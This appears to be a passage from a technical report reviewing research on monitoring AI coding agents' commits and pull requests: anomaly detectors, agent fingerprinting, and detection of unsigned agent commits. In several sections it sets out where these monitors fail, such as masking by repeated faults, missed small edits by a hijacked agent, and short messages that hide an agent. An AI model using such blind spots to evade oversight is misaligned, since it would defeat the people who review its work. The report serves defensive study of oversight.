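| Cassandra | 5,214 | 0.88 (1.00) | 0.38 (0.98) | 0.65 (0.96) |
| Airflow | 17,691 | 0.62 (0.99) | 0.14 (0.86) | 0.56 (0.98) |

Isolation Forest has the highest F1 in every repository except Tfjs. Soveizi and colleagues attribute Local Outlier Factor's weak results to its sensitivity to sparse data. In Airflow it reached a ROC AUC of 0.86, but its F1 was only 0.14. If there were as many true anomalies as alerts, that F1 would mean that only about 25 of the 177 alerts were right. The figures are each algorithm's best across several settings, including nine for Isolation Forest, so they are probably higher than a team would get on a new project.

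Calculating F1 or ROC AUC requires labels showing which commits really were anomalous. Soveizi and colleagues chose unsupervised methods partly because such labels are scarce, and they don't explain where they got the ones used here. Isolation Forest's perfect F1 on D3 means that it flagged every labelled anomaly and nothing else, so the number of labelled anomalies must have equalled the number of alerts produced by the 1% setting. That could be a coincidence in such a small repository. It would also happen if the labels came from another statistical ranking with the same cut-off, in which case F1 would measure how well the two rankings agree, not whether either finds commits that deserve attention.

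The three Cassandra commits that the researchers describe are more informative. Isolation Forest gave its highest score to a commit of roughly 34,000 lines. Local Outlier Factor picked out one that removed 3,134 lines and touched 458 files. The histogram method flagged one that added 25,000 lines and removed 2,600 to introduce a fuzz-testing tool, which looks for bugs by feeding software random input. The researchers don't report that any of these commits did harm. Sorting commits by the number of changed lines would probably have put at least two of them near the top without any machine learning.

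They also surveyed 15 IT professionals, including software engineers and project directors. Fourteen regarded the number of changed lines as a sign of an anomalous commit and twelve the number of files, but only three chose average file depth. Asked for examples, the respondents mentioned batches of changes in one commit, large reorganisations, bulk changes to settings, and unclear messages. The answers support the choice of features, but they are about features in general rather than commits that the algorithms had flagged, so they don't show how many alerts the respondents would have found useful.

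### Why earlier detectors flagged so many commits

Soveizi and colleagues justify their approach partly by the failings of earlier tools. They write that two of these tools flagged nearly half of all commits. One was UEDashboard, which Leite, Treude and Figueira Filho tested in *UEDashboard* (2015) on one month of a Brazilian team's commits. It flagged 98 of 215, or 46%.

UEDashboard flagged so many commits mostly because any one of its many checks was enough to flag a commit. It compared each commit with the same developer's average on eleven measures and flagged it if any measure was more than two standard deviations away. Leite and colleagues wanted about one event in 20 to count as unusual, but if eleven independent measures each flag 5% of ordinary commits, $1 - 0.95^{11}$, or 43%, of those commits will trigger at least one. The real measures overlap, because a big commit triggers several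 at once, and together they flagged 27%. Two further checks brought the total to 46%. They flagged changes to files that unusually many developers had edited or that had unusually many past edits, so even a harmless commit to a busy file could trigger them. Isolation Forest avoids this problem because it produces one score with one threshold, however many features it uses.

The other tool is a poor comparison because it looks for commits that introduced bugs, not for unusual commits. *Commit Guru* (Rosen, Grawi and Shihab, 2015) describes a tool that finds bug-fixing commits, traces the repaired lines to the commits that last changed them, and marks those earlier commits as "risky". It then uses them to predict which recent commits will need repair. The paper doesn't give the share of commits marked as risky, so "nearly half" rests on the later account. If the figure is right, it reflects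 how often developers introduce bugs more than how often the tool raises false alarms.

Soveizi and colleagues also write that a third detector produced a flood of false positives and that developers lost confidence in it. The original results are less dramatic. Goyal, Ferreira and colleagues (2017), in *Identifying unusual commits on GitHub*, asked 173 developers to rate commits from a project they knew. The detector had flagged 68% of the commits that developers found unusual, but by design three of every five commits in the survey were flagged ones, so a detector that flagged the same share at random would have caught about 60%. Developers agreed with 40% of the detector's strongest flags. The correlation between its score and their ratings was only 0.12, rising to 0.29 among participants who had mentioned size when asked what makes a commit stand out.

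Both older evaluations also tested whether unusual commits matter. In interviews by Leite and colleagues, five developers and a manager rated the tasks behind unusual commits harder than those behind usual ones (3.3 against 2.1 on a five-point scale) but not more critical (3.3 against 3.6, a difference that could easily be chance). Goyal and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.16 between their score and how important developers considered a commit. But after reading why a commit was an outlier (for example, because it changed a rarely edited file type), participants raised their rating of the most unusual commits more often than they lowered it.

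### No features for time, author or file name

None of the 17 features that Soveizi and colleagues used measures the time of day or the frequency of commits, although their extraction software provides timestamps. The detectors would therefore miss an agent stuck in a loop of small fixes. The earlier tools did measure time. UEDashboard recorded the time since the developer's previous commit, and Goyal and colleagues counted how many past commits fell around the same hour. In the repository of the text editor Atom, only 0.7% of commits came at around 10:00 UTC, so a commit at that hour got a higher score. Time of day was the only measure whose usefulness the participants in Goyal and colleagues' study disagreed on.

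Adding the hour to the 17 features would be easy. Covering frequency would require each row to describe an account's activity over a period instead of a single commit, and Isolation Forest could score such rows in the same way.

The commit's author is missing as well, so the algorithms compare a commit with the whole repository rather than with earlier commits from the same account. File names are also missing, so the algorithms could not detect that the refund commit changes deployment settings. These detectors could catch an agent that rewrites whole folders, but they would probably miss a hijacked agent that makes a small edit in a dangerous place.

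### How a common fault becomes normal

All three algorithms learn what is normal from the same commits that they score. This works as long as bad commits are rare and different from each other. Coding agents can break both conditions, because one faulty model or instruction may produce the same mistake in hundreds of commits.

Suppose that after an update a company's agent starts to reformat every file it opens, which adds about 2,000 changed lines to each commit. The first such commit stands out, scoring 0.82 if Isolation Forest isolates it after an average of 3 cuts in a sample of 256. A few weeks later, a tenth of the commits have the fault, so a sample contains about 26 of them. Three cuts may still separate these 26 from the rest, but separating them from each other takes about $c(26) \approx 5.7$ more. Their average path is then 8.7 cuts and their score is 0.56, not far above that of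 an ordinary commit.

The other two methods fail in similar ways. Soveizi and colleagues set Local Outlier Factor to compare each commit with 10 to 50 neighbours. Once more than 50 commits share the fault and closely resemble one another, their nearest neighbours are all faulty too, and their outlier factors fall to about 1. The histogram method adds 3 to a commit's score for a value found in 0.1% of commits, but only 1 for a value found in 10%.

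Statisticians call this *masking*, because the outliers hide one another. Liu, Ting and Zhou (2012) argued in *Isolation-based anomaly detection* that small samples let Isolation Forest deal with it. If 20 faulty commits are scattered through a history as long as Airflow's, most samples of 256 will contain at most one of them, so they cannot hide one another. The samples of 10% to 30% in the Amsterdam study would contain between two and six on average, which makes masking more likely. No sample size helps once a tenth of all commits have the fault, because a random sample keeps the same proportion.

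Conversely, in a repository where agents write most of the commits, with messages several sentences long, a person's nine-word message could become the outlier. The detector would then flag people's commits for review while scoring a fault the agent repeats as normal.

One remedy is to train the algorithm on commits from before the fault began. MathWorks, which makes the engineering software MATLAB, documents this use of Isolation Forest, in which the user trains it on data without outliers and then scores new data. However, the team needs a period whose commits it trusts, and a fixed baseline will also flag legitimate changes in how the agent works. A team could run both a fixed baseline and one that keeps updating. If the fixed baseline flags a kind of commit that the updated one doesn't, the agent's behavior has probably changed, and someone can check whether the team intended that.

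## What pull requests from five coding agents normally look like

Both fixed and updating baselines require knowing what an agent's changes normally look like. Most of the public evidence comes from pull requests that agents opened in 2025 and researchers analysed in 2026. The agents differ a lot in the size of their changes and how they describe them, but each agent's figures also depend on which repositories the researchers chose.

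### The AIDev dataset

*AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 public GitHub repositories, collected up to 1 August 2025. OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code opened them, with Codex responsible for most. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) describes the dataset's first release, in which Codex opened 411,621 of 456,535 pull requests, although OpenAI had launched it only in May 2025. An average over the whole dataset therefore mostly reflects Codex's pull requests.

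Most studies use a subset of AIDev with 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories that have more than 100 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity. The subset includes the commits, diffs, comments and reviews. Codex still accounts for 65% of the pull requests, and Claude Code for only 1.4%.

The labels come from agent signatures, which vary in reliability. Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts, and Cursor usually appears as the committer. AIDev's only signature for Claude Code is the co-author line, so pull requests from developers who turned that line off are either missing from the dataset or labelled as human.

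### Size, commits and review

In *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (2026), Popescu, Gros and colleagues took a broader sample of 111,969 pull requests from June to August 2025, with no minimum number of stars. They included Google's Jules instead of Cursor. Codex alone had opened about 1.1 million pull requests in those months, so they sampled the busiest agents across hours and days to get groups of similar size. They recorded at most 100 commits, files or reviews per pull request. The averages below are their totals divided by the number of pull requests.

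| Author | Pull requests | Commits per pull request | Files per pull request | Reviews per pull request | Share in repositories with no stars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 20,835 | 1.3 | 4.4 | 0.09 | 75% |
| Jules | 18,468 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 0.18 | 76% |
| Devin | 14,045 | 3.7 | 9.4 | 0.49 | 64% |
| Copilot | 18,563 | 3.8 | 8.5 | 1.11 | 60% |
| Claude Code | 19,148 | 4.3 | 13.3 | 0.66 | 52% |
| People | 20,910 | 4.9 | 9.3 | 1.02 | 41% |

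The median pull request changed about 60 lines when a person wrote it and 376 when Claude Code did. Codex's pull requests were about as large as people's, so one of 400 lines is ordinary for Claude Code but much larger than usual for Codex. Nearly half of Claude Code's pull requests touched a Markdown file, a text format common in documentation. Python appeared in 27% of Codex's pull requests, compared with 15% of people's.

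Half of the merged Codex pull requests were merged within 30 seconds of opening, while the median for people was 24 minutes. Popescu and colleagues suggest that developers may have already reviewed the code in Codex's own interface, which would leave no record of the review on GitHub. If so, a rule that flags fast merges with no recorded review would produce mostly false alarms for Codex.

Copilot's changes were typically larger than people's in this sample. Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, found the opposite when they compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of merged human ones from the same popular Python repositories and periods. The likely reason is that the human pull requests in the two studies came from different kinds of repositories, and a pull request to an established project is not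 much like one to a hobby repository.

### Tasks and merge rates

Li and colleagues had a GPT model label the purpose of each pull request in the popular repositories. The shares below come from the counts in *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026).

| Agent | New features | Bug fixes | Documentation | Build and automated checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 46% | 20% | 12% | 3.0% |
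| Copilot | 33% | 40% | 9% | 3.8% |
| Devin | 39% | 26% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Cursor | 40% | 27% | 13% | 3.8% |
| Claude Code | 54% | 25% | 7% | 2.8% |

Copilot's large share of fixes fits how people use it. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), maintainers start it by assigning it a GitHub issue, which is often a bug report. All five agents work on the build setup or automated checks in about one pull request in thirty, so these changes are uncommon but not suspicious in themselves.

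For merge rates, Mazloomzadeh and colleagues collected closed pull requests up to 20 November 2025 from Python repositories with more than 100 stars. They fitted a model in which each repository has its own tendency to merge, $u$:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{merged}) = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{agent}} + \beta_{\text{period}} + u_{\text{repository}}$$

Setting $u$ to its average gives an estimate of how each agent would do in a typical repository. The raw rates here cover the 309 repositories with at least two agent pull requests.

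| Agent | Merged, raw | Merged, adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 79% | 84% |
| Codex | 91% | 74% |
| Cursor | 55% | 64% |
| Copilot | 70% | 60% |
| Devin | 38% | 43% |

Adjustment lowers Codex's rate by 17 points, presumably because much of its work was in repositories that merge almost everything. The difference matters to a team that wants an alert when an agent's work keeps failing review. If outcomes were independent, the chance of five rejections in a row would be less than 1 in 100,000 at Codex's raw rate, but about 1 in 770 at its adjusted rate. At Devin's raw rate the chance is about 9%, so the same run would be weak evidence of a problem.

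### How much depends on the repository

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured this dependence for the time between opening a pull request and merging or closing it. He used the repositories in AIDev's popular part that had at least ten agent pull requests, and split the variation in waiting times into a part between repositories, $\tau^2$, and a part within them, $\sigma^2$. The share between repositories is

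$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

It came to 0.39, even after he accounted for the agent, the size and type of change, and the repository's popularity, language, age and size. The exact figure depends somewhat on one unusual repository, and removing it lowers the result to 0.31. Repositories also differed more in how they handled agents than in how they handled people. In 280 repositories with enough pull requests from both agents and people, the between-repository variance was 1.76 times as large for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18).

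A baseline for Codex in general would therefore miss much of what is normal for Codex in one project. But most repositories have too little data for their own baseline. Only 404 of the 2,807 repositories in AIDev's popular part had ten or more agent pull requests in the seven months it covers. Ten pull requests are hardly enough to estimate an average, let alone the rare values that a detector needs to recognise.

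### Naming the agent from 41 features

An agent's habits, which researchers call its behavioural fingerprint, may identify it even without a signature. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) tested this on 33,580 pull requests from AIDev's popular subset. It measured 53 features of each and dropped 12 that closely tracked others. The remaining 41 cover commit messages (such as length and the share with several lines), the description (bullet points, links), the change (number of files, how evenly it is spread across them), the code (comments, conditional statements) and the time of submission.

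He then used XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, to predict which agent produced each pull request. He trained it on four fifths of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts so that every pull request was tested.

The classifier's F1-score was 0.972, averaged across the agents in proportion to their number of pull requests. Codex and Copilot scored 0.99, Devin 0.94, Cursor 0.85 and Claude Code 0.67, for an unweighted average of 0.89. The classifier correctly classified only 57% of Claude Code's 458 pull requests and misclassified 137 of them as Devin's.

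The paper's account of the agents' habits is less reliable than its accuracy figures. It describes Codex as writing extensive multi-line commit messages, because the share of such messages had 67.5% of the importance in the classifier that separated Codex from the other agents. But importance only measures how much a feature helps, and a feature can help because an agent scores low on it. For Devin, the conclusion credits conventional commits with 48.9% of the importance, though the analysis gives that figure for multi-line messages. (Conventional commits begin with a label such as "feat:" or "fix:".)

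*AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) gave a more accurate picture by first removing signatures, links to the tools and the agents' names, and then measuring the direction of each difference. A co-author line can make a one-line message count as multi-line. Before the removal, 84% of Devin's commit messages had several lines, but afterwards only 28% did. For Copilot, the share fell from 55% to 2%.

| Agent | Habits that remain without the marks |
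|---|---|
| Codex | Brief in everything: few commits, short titles and descriptions, a median commit message of 35 characters |
| Copilot | An "Initial plan" commit at the start of 97% of pull requests; long descriptions; a link to the issue in 84% |
| Devin | Long commit messages, 46% of them in conventional format |
| Cursor | Plain descriptions with few bullet points; headings in only 28% |
| Claude Code | A summary line followed by bullet points in 74% of pull requests; a median commit message of 231 characters |

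XGBoost still reached a weighted F1 of 0.954 without the marks, so the fingerprints are real, even though the first description of Codex's fingerprint was backwards.

### How AgenTag groups pull requests

AgenTag places each pull request on a kind of map instead of matching it to a fixed list of agents. Language models convert the title, description, commit messages and added code into lists of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. The best version combines these lists with the 41 features. A small neural network then reduces everything to 128 numbers, which are the pull request's coordinates on the map.

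*Contrastive learning* trains the network to put pull requests by the same agent close together and those by different agents far apart. In its standard form, the loss for pull request $i$ is

$$L_i = -\frac{1}{|P(i)|}\sum_{p \in P(i)} \log \frac{\exp(z_i \cdot z_p/\tau)}{\sum_{a \neq i} \exp(z_i \cdot z_a/\tau)}$$

$z$ stands for the coordinates, $P(i)$ is the set of other pull requests in the batch by the same agent, and $\tau$ is now a constant that sets how strongly small differences in similarity count. Suppose a Codex pull request has a similarity of 0.8 to another Codex pull request, and of 0.6 and 0.2 to two by Devin. With $\tau = 0.1$, the fraction is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. If training lowers the 0.6 to 0.3, the fraction rises to 0.99 and the loss falls to 0.01.

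After training, AgenTag calculates the average position of each agent's pull requests, called a centroid, and assigns a new pull request to the nearest one. It reached a weighted F1 of 0.957 and a macro F1 of 0.840. Macro F1 is the plain average over agents. With $n_k$ pull requests by agent $k$ out of $N$, the two are

$$F1_{\text{weighted}} = \sum_{k=1}^{5} \frac{n_k}{N}F1_k, \qquad F1_{\text{macro}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5} F1_k$$

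The gap between the two figures comes from the rarer agents. Codex and Copilot scored 0.98 and Devin 0.90, but Cursor scored 0.78 and Claude Code 0.56. Claude Code counts for so little in the weighted figure that if its score fell to zero, the figure would drop by less than 0.01. For a company that uses mostly Claude Code, the 0.56 is therefore more relevant than the weighted 0.96.

Text identifies agents far better than code. In a sample capped at 2,500 pull requests per agent, titles, descriptions and commit messages together gave a weighted F1 of 0.890, compared with 0.589 for the added code alone. Adding code to the best combination of text and features did not improve it. Ghaleb got similarly weak results from three other ways of representing the code, though none of the language models was trained for this task and they processed only the first 4,000 characters. Earlier research on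 human programmers found that code style was the main clue to authorship.

New agents appear often, so AgenTag can also flag a pull request that is unlike those of any agent it was trained on. Ghaleb tested this by leaving each of the five agents out of training in turn. The mean ROC AUC was 0.837, which he considers good enough to choose pull requests for review but not to settle who wrote them. AgenTag can also add a new agent from ten labelled examples without retraining, but the macro F1 over all five agents is then only 0.674.

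### Using a fingerprint as a baseline

Suppose a company's account has always run Codex, with one commit per pull request and messages of about 35 characters. It then starts submitting pull requests with four commits each, and every commit message has a summary line and a bulleted list. These pull requests aren't unusual for GitHub as a whole, but on AgenTag's map they are far from the account's usual position and close to Claude Code's. Someone may have stolen the account's credential and connected a different agent to it, or a developer may have switched tools without telling anyone.

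One odd pull request would be weak evidence, but several would be stronger. Ghaleb's first classifier misattributed 0.4% of Codex's pull requests. At that rate, the chance of three or more errors among 20 pull requests is about one in 14,000, so an alert set to fire at three would rarely be false. For Claude Code, with 43% of pull requests misattributed, eight or nine errors in 20 would be normal and the same alert would fire almost constantly. These calculations assume that errors are independent, but an unusual project could cause many at once. The 0.4% rate is also optimistic for a new project, because the classifier was trained on other pull requests from many of the same repositories. When Ghaleb tested AgenTag's text-only version on repositories that were not in its training data, its macro F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.738.

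Both fingerprinting studies tested whether fingerprints can identify an agent, but not whether they can detect misbehaviour. Their data label which agent opened each pull request, but not whether the agent was malfunctioning, hijacked or acting outside its task. The finding about text suggests that fingerprints would help little in such cases. If an intruder's instructions steered a Codex session, Codex would still write the commit messages, probably as briefly as ever. The harm would be in the code, which fingerprints use least.

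### Harmless changes in a profile

A new model or task can shift an agent's profile harmlessly, and so can an instruction file such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which many repositories contain. Adding the line "keep commit messages under ten words" to such a file could immediately erase much of Claude Code's fingerprint.

Ghaleb came closest to measuring such drift when he trained AgenTag's text-only version on the earliest 70% of pull requests and tested it on the latest 30%. The data span about seven months, from December 2024 to July 2025. Weighted F1 fell only from 0.947 to 0.933, but macro F1 fell from 0.805 to 0.749. Devin's score fell from 0.88 to 0.71, the largest drop he reports for any agent. Claude Code's fell only from 0.45 to 0.43, because it was already low. The test cannot separate the effect of new models from that of new tasks, projects or templates.

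There is some indirect evidence about how tasks affect fingerprints. When Ghaleb held out one programming language at a time, macro F1 ranged from 0.43 for HTML to 0.71 for Rust, so a fingerprint learned in one kind of project may fit another poorly. He left the effect of instruction files to future work. Russo found such files in 53.5% of the repositories he checked, and their presence explained less than 2.5% of the differences between repositories in waiting times, reviews and rejections. But he measured how people handled the pull requests, not how the agents wrote them, and recorded only whether a file existed, not its contents.

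None of these studies isolated the effect of a model update, and the newest pull requests in AIDev are more than a year old. They predate, for example, the temporary drop in Copilot's "Initial plan" lines in early 2026. A team could measure an update's effect by giving the old and new versions the same few dozen tasks before switching. It could then use the new version's pull requests to start a fresh baseline.

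## Picking out unsigned agent commits among 7.8 million

An agent's baseline is incomplete if some of its commits lack its signature. Those commits usually end up in a developer's history, where they distort the record of how that person works. Horikawa and colleagues tested whether a detector could find such commits from their content. Their best detector found about half of the agent commits, but two thirds of the commits it flagged had no known link to an agent.

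### How often signatures are missing

Unsigned agent commits are hard to count because they look like commits by people. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a rare project where the true number is known. All 2,778 commits in its repository came from sessions with language models, but only 788 (28.4%) are attributed to an account named after an agent or list an agent as co-author. The paper is open about its use of language models, so the missing signatures probably come from how people set up the agents rather than from a wish to hide them.

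Some projects don't want agents to mark their commits. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026) examined instruction files such as CLAUDE.md and found that, among projects with rules for commit messages, 7.4% forbid agents to credit themselves and 3.5% require it. Disclosure also differs between people on the same project. In one project covered by *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026), half of the commits made in 2026 disclose the use of AI, but a single maintainer made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

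Researchers can also miss signatures that do exist. For *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, Khosravani and Mockus (2026) searched more than 180 million repositories. They found 28,154 commits when they looked only for Claude Code's own account, and 850,157 when they also searched commit messages for signature lines. For Codex, they found only 843 commits, although AIDev lists 814,522 Codex pull requests. They attribute this gap to squash merging, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one new commit and can drop the agent's name.

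A signature can also be wrong. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft caught sneaking "Co-Authored-by Copilot" into VS Code commits*, Microsoft's code editor added a Copilot co-author line to commits even when developers had turned off its AI features. The Microsoft developer responsible called it a mistake and promised to change the default back. One user quoted in Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* worried about appearing to use an AI tool their company had not approved.

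Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether an agent wrote the code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request that added 8,770 lines to a media player and changed 95 files. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, but the contributor said that AI had only autocompleted code, and none of the commits had a signature. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, though they had no better evidence than he did.

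### Hiding the signatures from the detectors

To test detectors on commits of known authorship, Horikawa and colleagues took signed agent commits and hid the signatures. Their dataset has 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 public repositories, covering three fifteen-month periods. The first, from March 2020 to June 2021, predates AI coding assistants. The second, from September 2023 to December 2024, falls after assistants arrived but before agents became common. The third, from June 2025 to August 2026, contains all 169,761 agent commits. Claude Code wrote 83% of these, and Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Jules wrote the rest. The researchers left out Codex because its commits carry no mark that their rules could recognise.

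The researchers labeled a commit "human" if they found no sign of AI assistance and the account was not a known bot, so a person did not necessarily write the code. Anthropic lets users replace Claude Code's co-author line with any text, so a commit that discloses the agent in unusual words might count as human.

Masking removed every line that contained an agent's attribution, a link to its tool or a vendor's template, and replaced any remaining tool names with a placeholder. In the refund commit from the start of this report, masking would delete the co-author line and leave the title, the four sentences of explanation and the diff.

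One of the main detectors was XGBoost, the decision-tree method that Ghaleb used to identify the agent behind a pull request. The researchers measured 39 features of each commit: 10 of the message, 8 of the types of file changed, 4 of the shape of the diff, and 17 of the style and vocabulary of the code. They then removed overlapping features, leaving 32.

The other main detector used the words themselves. TF-IDF ("term frequency–inverse document frequency") gives each term $t$ in a commit $c$ a weight, which in its standard form is

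$$w(t,c) = \text{tf}(t,c)\cdot\log\frac{N}{\text{df}(t)}$$

Here $\text{tf}$ is the number of times the term appears in the commit, $N$ is the number of commits, and $\text{df}$ is the number of commits that contain the term. The weight is close to zero for a word found in nearly every commit and high for a rare word that one commit repeats. A logistic regression then learns which terms indicate an agent.

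Like Ghaleb, the researchers rotated five parts of the data between training and testing, but they kept each repository within a single part so that a detector could not succeed by learning, for example, that agents do most of the work on one library. The main test covered the 2,704,768 third-period commits with a full diff available. Agents had made 5.9% of them.

### Long messages and ordinary code

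Agents' commit messages are much longer than people's. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code message has 73 words and the median human message has 10. The code itself differs much less. Horikawa and colleagues measured the differences with *Cliff's delta*, which compares a random agent commit $X$ with a random human commit $Y$ from the same repository:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y)$$

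It is 0 if neither group tends to have higher values and 1 if the agent's value is always higher. The numbers in brackets in the table are the corresponding chance that the agent's value is higher, counting a tie as half.

| Feature | Claude Code | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the message | 0.693 (85%) | 0.422 (71%) |
| Distinct terms in the added code | 0.264 (63%) | 0.101 (55%) |
| Changed lines per file | 0.193 (60%) | 0.063 (53%) |
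| Message starts with a label such as "fix:" | 0.021 (51%) | 0.000 (50%) |

Given two commits, one of them Claude Code's, picking the one with the longer message would be right about 85% of the time, and picking the one with more changed lines per file only 60%.

Human commits also changed. Their messages were already getting longer before agents arrived, but the size of the changes grew mostly afterwards. The median was 16 changed lines in the first two periods and 21 in the third. People may be making larger changes because AI helps them write the code. Some of the growth could also come from unsigned agent commits counted as human, which would have been rare before 2025. The data cannot separate these explanations.

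This drift affects the choice of baseline. XGBoost's ROC AUC was 0.792 against human commits from the same period as the agents', but 0.841 when the researchers trained it against human commits from 2023–24. Older human commits are easier to tell from an agent's, so they make a detector look better than it would be in use. For the same reason, a team that uses its developers' 2023 commits as the human baseline may find that the same developers' current commits look a little like an agent's.

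### Two false alarms for every agent commit found

TF-IDF did best in the main test, with a ROC AUC of 0.859. At the threshold that the researchers had chosen on separate data, its precision was 0.332 and its recall 0.497. In 1,000 commits with the same share of agents, that would mean:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent commits | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Human commits | 59 | 882 | 941 |
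| Total | 88 | 912 | 1,000 |

The detector is too inaccurate to separate an agent's history from a person's. If a team used it to build two baselines, the "agent" baseline would contain 88 commits, two thirds of them by people. The "human" baseline would improve slightly, from 5.9% agent commits to 3.3%.

Reviewing only the most suspicious commits would still produce mostly false alarms and miss most agent commits. Among the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 31.6% were by agents. In the example, a reviewer would read ten commits and find three of the 59 agent commits.

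A large language model did not clearly do better than the simpler methods. The researchers gave OpenAI's gpt-6-sol 16 labelled examples and had it score 4,000 commits, half of them by agents. Its ROC AUC was 0.802, compared with 0.783 for XGBoost on the same commits, a difference that could be due to chance. If agents had written their real share of the commits, gpt-6-sol would catch about 47 of the 59 agent commits but also flag about 280 human ones.

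TF-IDF's weighted F1, the measure that Ghaleb reported for AgenTag, was 0.919. A detector that labelled every commit human would score about 0.912, because people made 94% of the commits. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that authorship studies report precision at the real share of agent commits.

The precision of 0.332 is uncertain, because some of the apparent false alarms may be unsigned agent commits. Ghaleb found explicit signs of an agent in 5.0% of the human-labelled AIDev pull requests he checked. If 5% of the "human" commits here were also by agents and the detector caught half of them, about 23 of the 59 false alarms would be correct detections, and precision would be about 60%. The agent labels could also be wrong, since a person may have written most of a commit that carries an agent's signature. Horikawa and colleagues don't know which effect is larger and plan to inspect the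 highest-scoring human-labelled commits by hand.

Commits whose signatures researchers have masked may also differ from commits that never had one. People who turn signatures off may use agents for different work or edit the results more. The study could not test detectors on those commits because nobody has labelled them.

### Comparing commits of the same size

Most of the detectors' success came from message length. TF-IDF reached the same 0.859 with only the messages, but 0.716 with only the diffs. Without the message features, XGBoost fell from 0.792 to 0.645. A detector that used only the message's word count and the numbers of changed lines and files reached 0.789, so the other features hardly helped.

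To find out what remains without these differences, the researchers paired each agent commit with a human commit from the same repository, programming language and month. Both commits also had to fall into the same ranges for message length, changed lines and changed files. For example, a 73-word message could only be matched with one of 51 to 200 words, and a 60-line change with one of 11 to 100 lines.

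| | XGBoost, all commits | XGBoost, similar size | TF-IDF, similar size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0.786 | 0.543 | 0.600 |
| Copilot | 0.824 | 0.692 | 0.737 |

XGBoost scored 0.543 for Claude Code, which is close to guessing. TF-IDF on the diffs alone did no better, scoring 0.533 for Claude Code and 0.545 for Copilot.

The matched test may somewhat understate the detector's accuracy. People seldom write messages of more than 50 words, so the human half of these pairs consists of unusual commits. If Claude Code wrote some of them without signing, the detector had to distinguish Claude Code's commits from other Claude Code commits. The researchers acknowledge that matching changes the test population, but they cannot say how much that affects the result.

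Copilot's figures would have been even higher if the researchers had left the co-author and "Initial plan" lines in its messages. Masking the agents' names does not hide the co-author line, because Copilot lists the person who set the task. About 85% of Copilot's messages had a co-author line, compared with 6% of human ones, and many also had an "Initial plan" line. When TF-IDF could use both, its ROC AUC on the matched Copilot commits rose from 0.737 to 0.907. That detector would mostly be recognising GitHub's procedure for merging Copilot's pull requests, and it would fail if GitHub changed it.

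Message length is also easy to change, often for reasons unrelated to hiding an agent. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* reports that 10% of its projects with commit-message rules limit the length of the first line. A team might ask for short messages because it finds them easier to read, which would make its agents harder to recognise. Conversely, a developer who writes code by hand but has an AI describe it may look like an agent.

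Horikawa and colleagues recorded the hour and day of the week of each commit to compare the groups, but did not use them for detection. They also scored each commit separately, so they could not use the rate of commits. The study therefore leaves open whether timing could reveal an account that commits steadily through the night.

### Agents the detector had not seen

New coding agents keep appearing, and a detector has no examples of their commits at first. To simulate this, the researchers left one agent out of the training data, along with every repository where it appeared. They then tested whether the detector could tell that agent's commits from people's.

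| Agent left out | Commits tested | XGBoost ROC AUC | TF-IDF ROC AUC | XGBoost recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 141,034 | 0.702 | 0.524 | 0.5% |
| Copilot | 27,179 | 0.706 | 0.630 | 25.0% |
| Cursor | 1,160 | 0.898 | 0.739 | 55.2% |
| Devin | 75 | 0.893 | 0.889 | 70.7% |
| Jules | 313 | 0.921 | 0.835 | 54.6% |

TF-IDF was the best detector for agents in its training data, but it was little better than guessing for Claude Code when that agent was left out of training. The words that identify one agent's commits apparently don't help much in identifying another's. XGBoost did better because it relies mostly on length and size, which are more similar across agents.

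The detector's recall for Claude Code was still only 0.5%, or about 700 of 141,034 commits. The researchers had chosen the threshold using agents the detector had been trained on, and almost none of Claude Code's commits scored above it. Claude Code wrote 6.9% of the flagged commits, hardly more than its 6.0% share of the test set. With a threshold of 0.5, recall would have been 12.3%. A team facing a new agent has no labelled commits for choosing a better threshold, so the ROC AUC of 0.702 would be of little use.

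The results for the three smaller agents look better, but they come from few commits. Claude Code also supplied most of the agent commits in the training data for these results. Jules, like Claude Code, writes long messages, with a median of 56 words, and the detector may have recognised Jules because of that similarity. An agent that writes short messages would probably be harder to find.

The amount of training data doesn't explain the differences. When Claude Code was left out, only 6,527 agent commits remained for training, compared with at least 146,865 when any one of the three smaller agents was left out. The researchers repeated the tests with 6,527 agent commits and 446,694 human ones in every case, and the ROC AUCs hardly changed.

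### Copilot's fall and recovery

Detectors also have to work on commits made after their training. Horikawa and colleagues trained XGBoost on commits from June 2025 and tested it, without retraining, on each of the following fourteen months. Its ROC AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then rose to 0.78 by August 2026.

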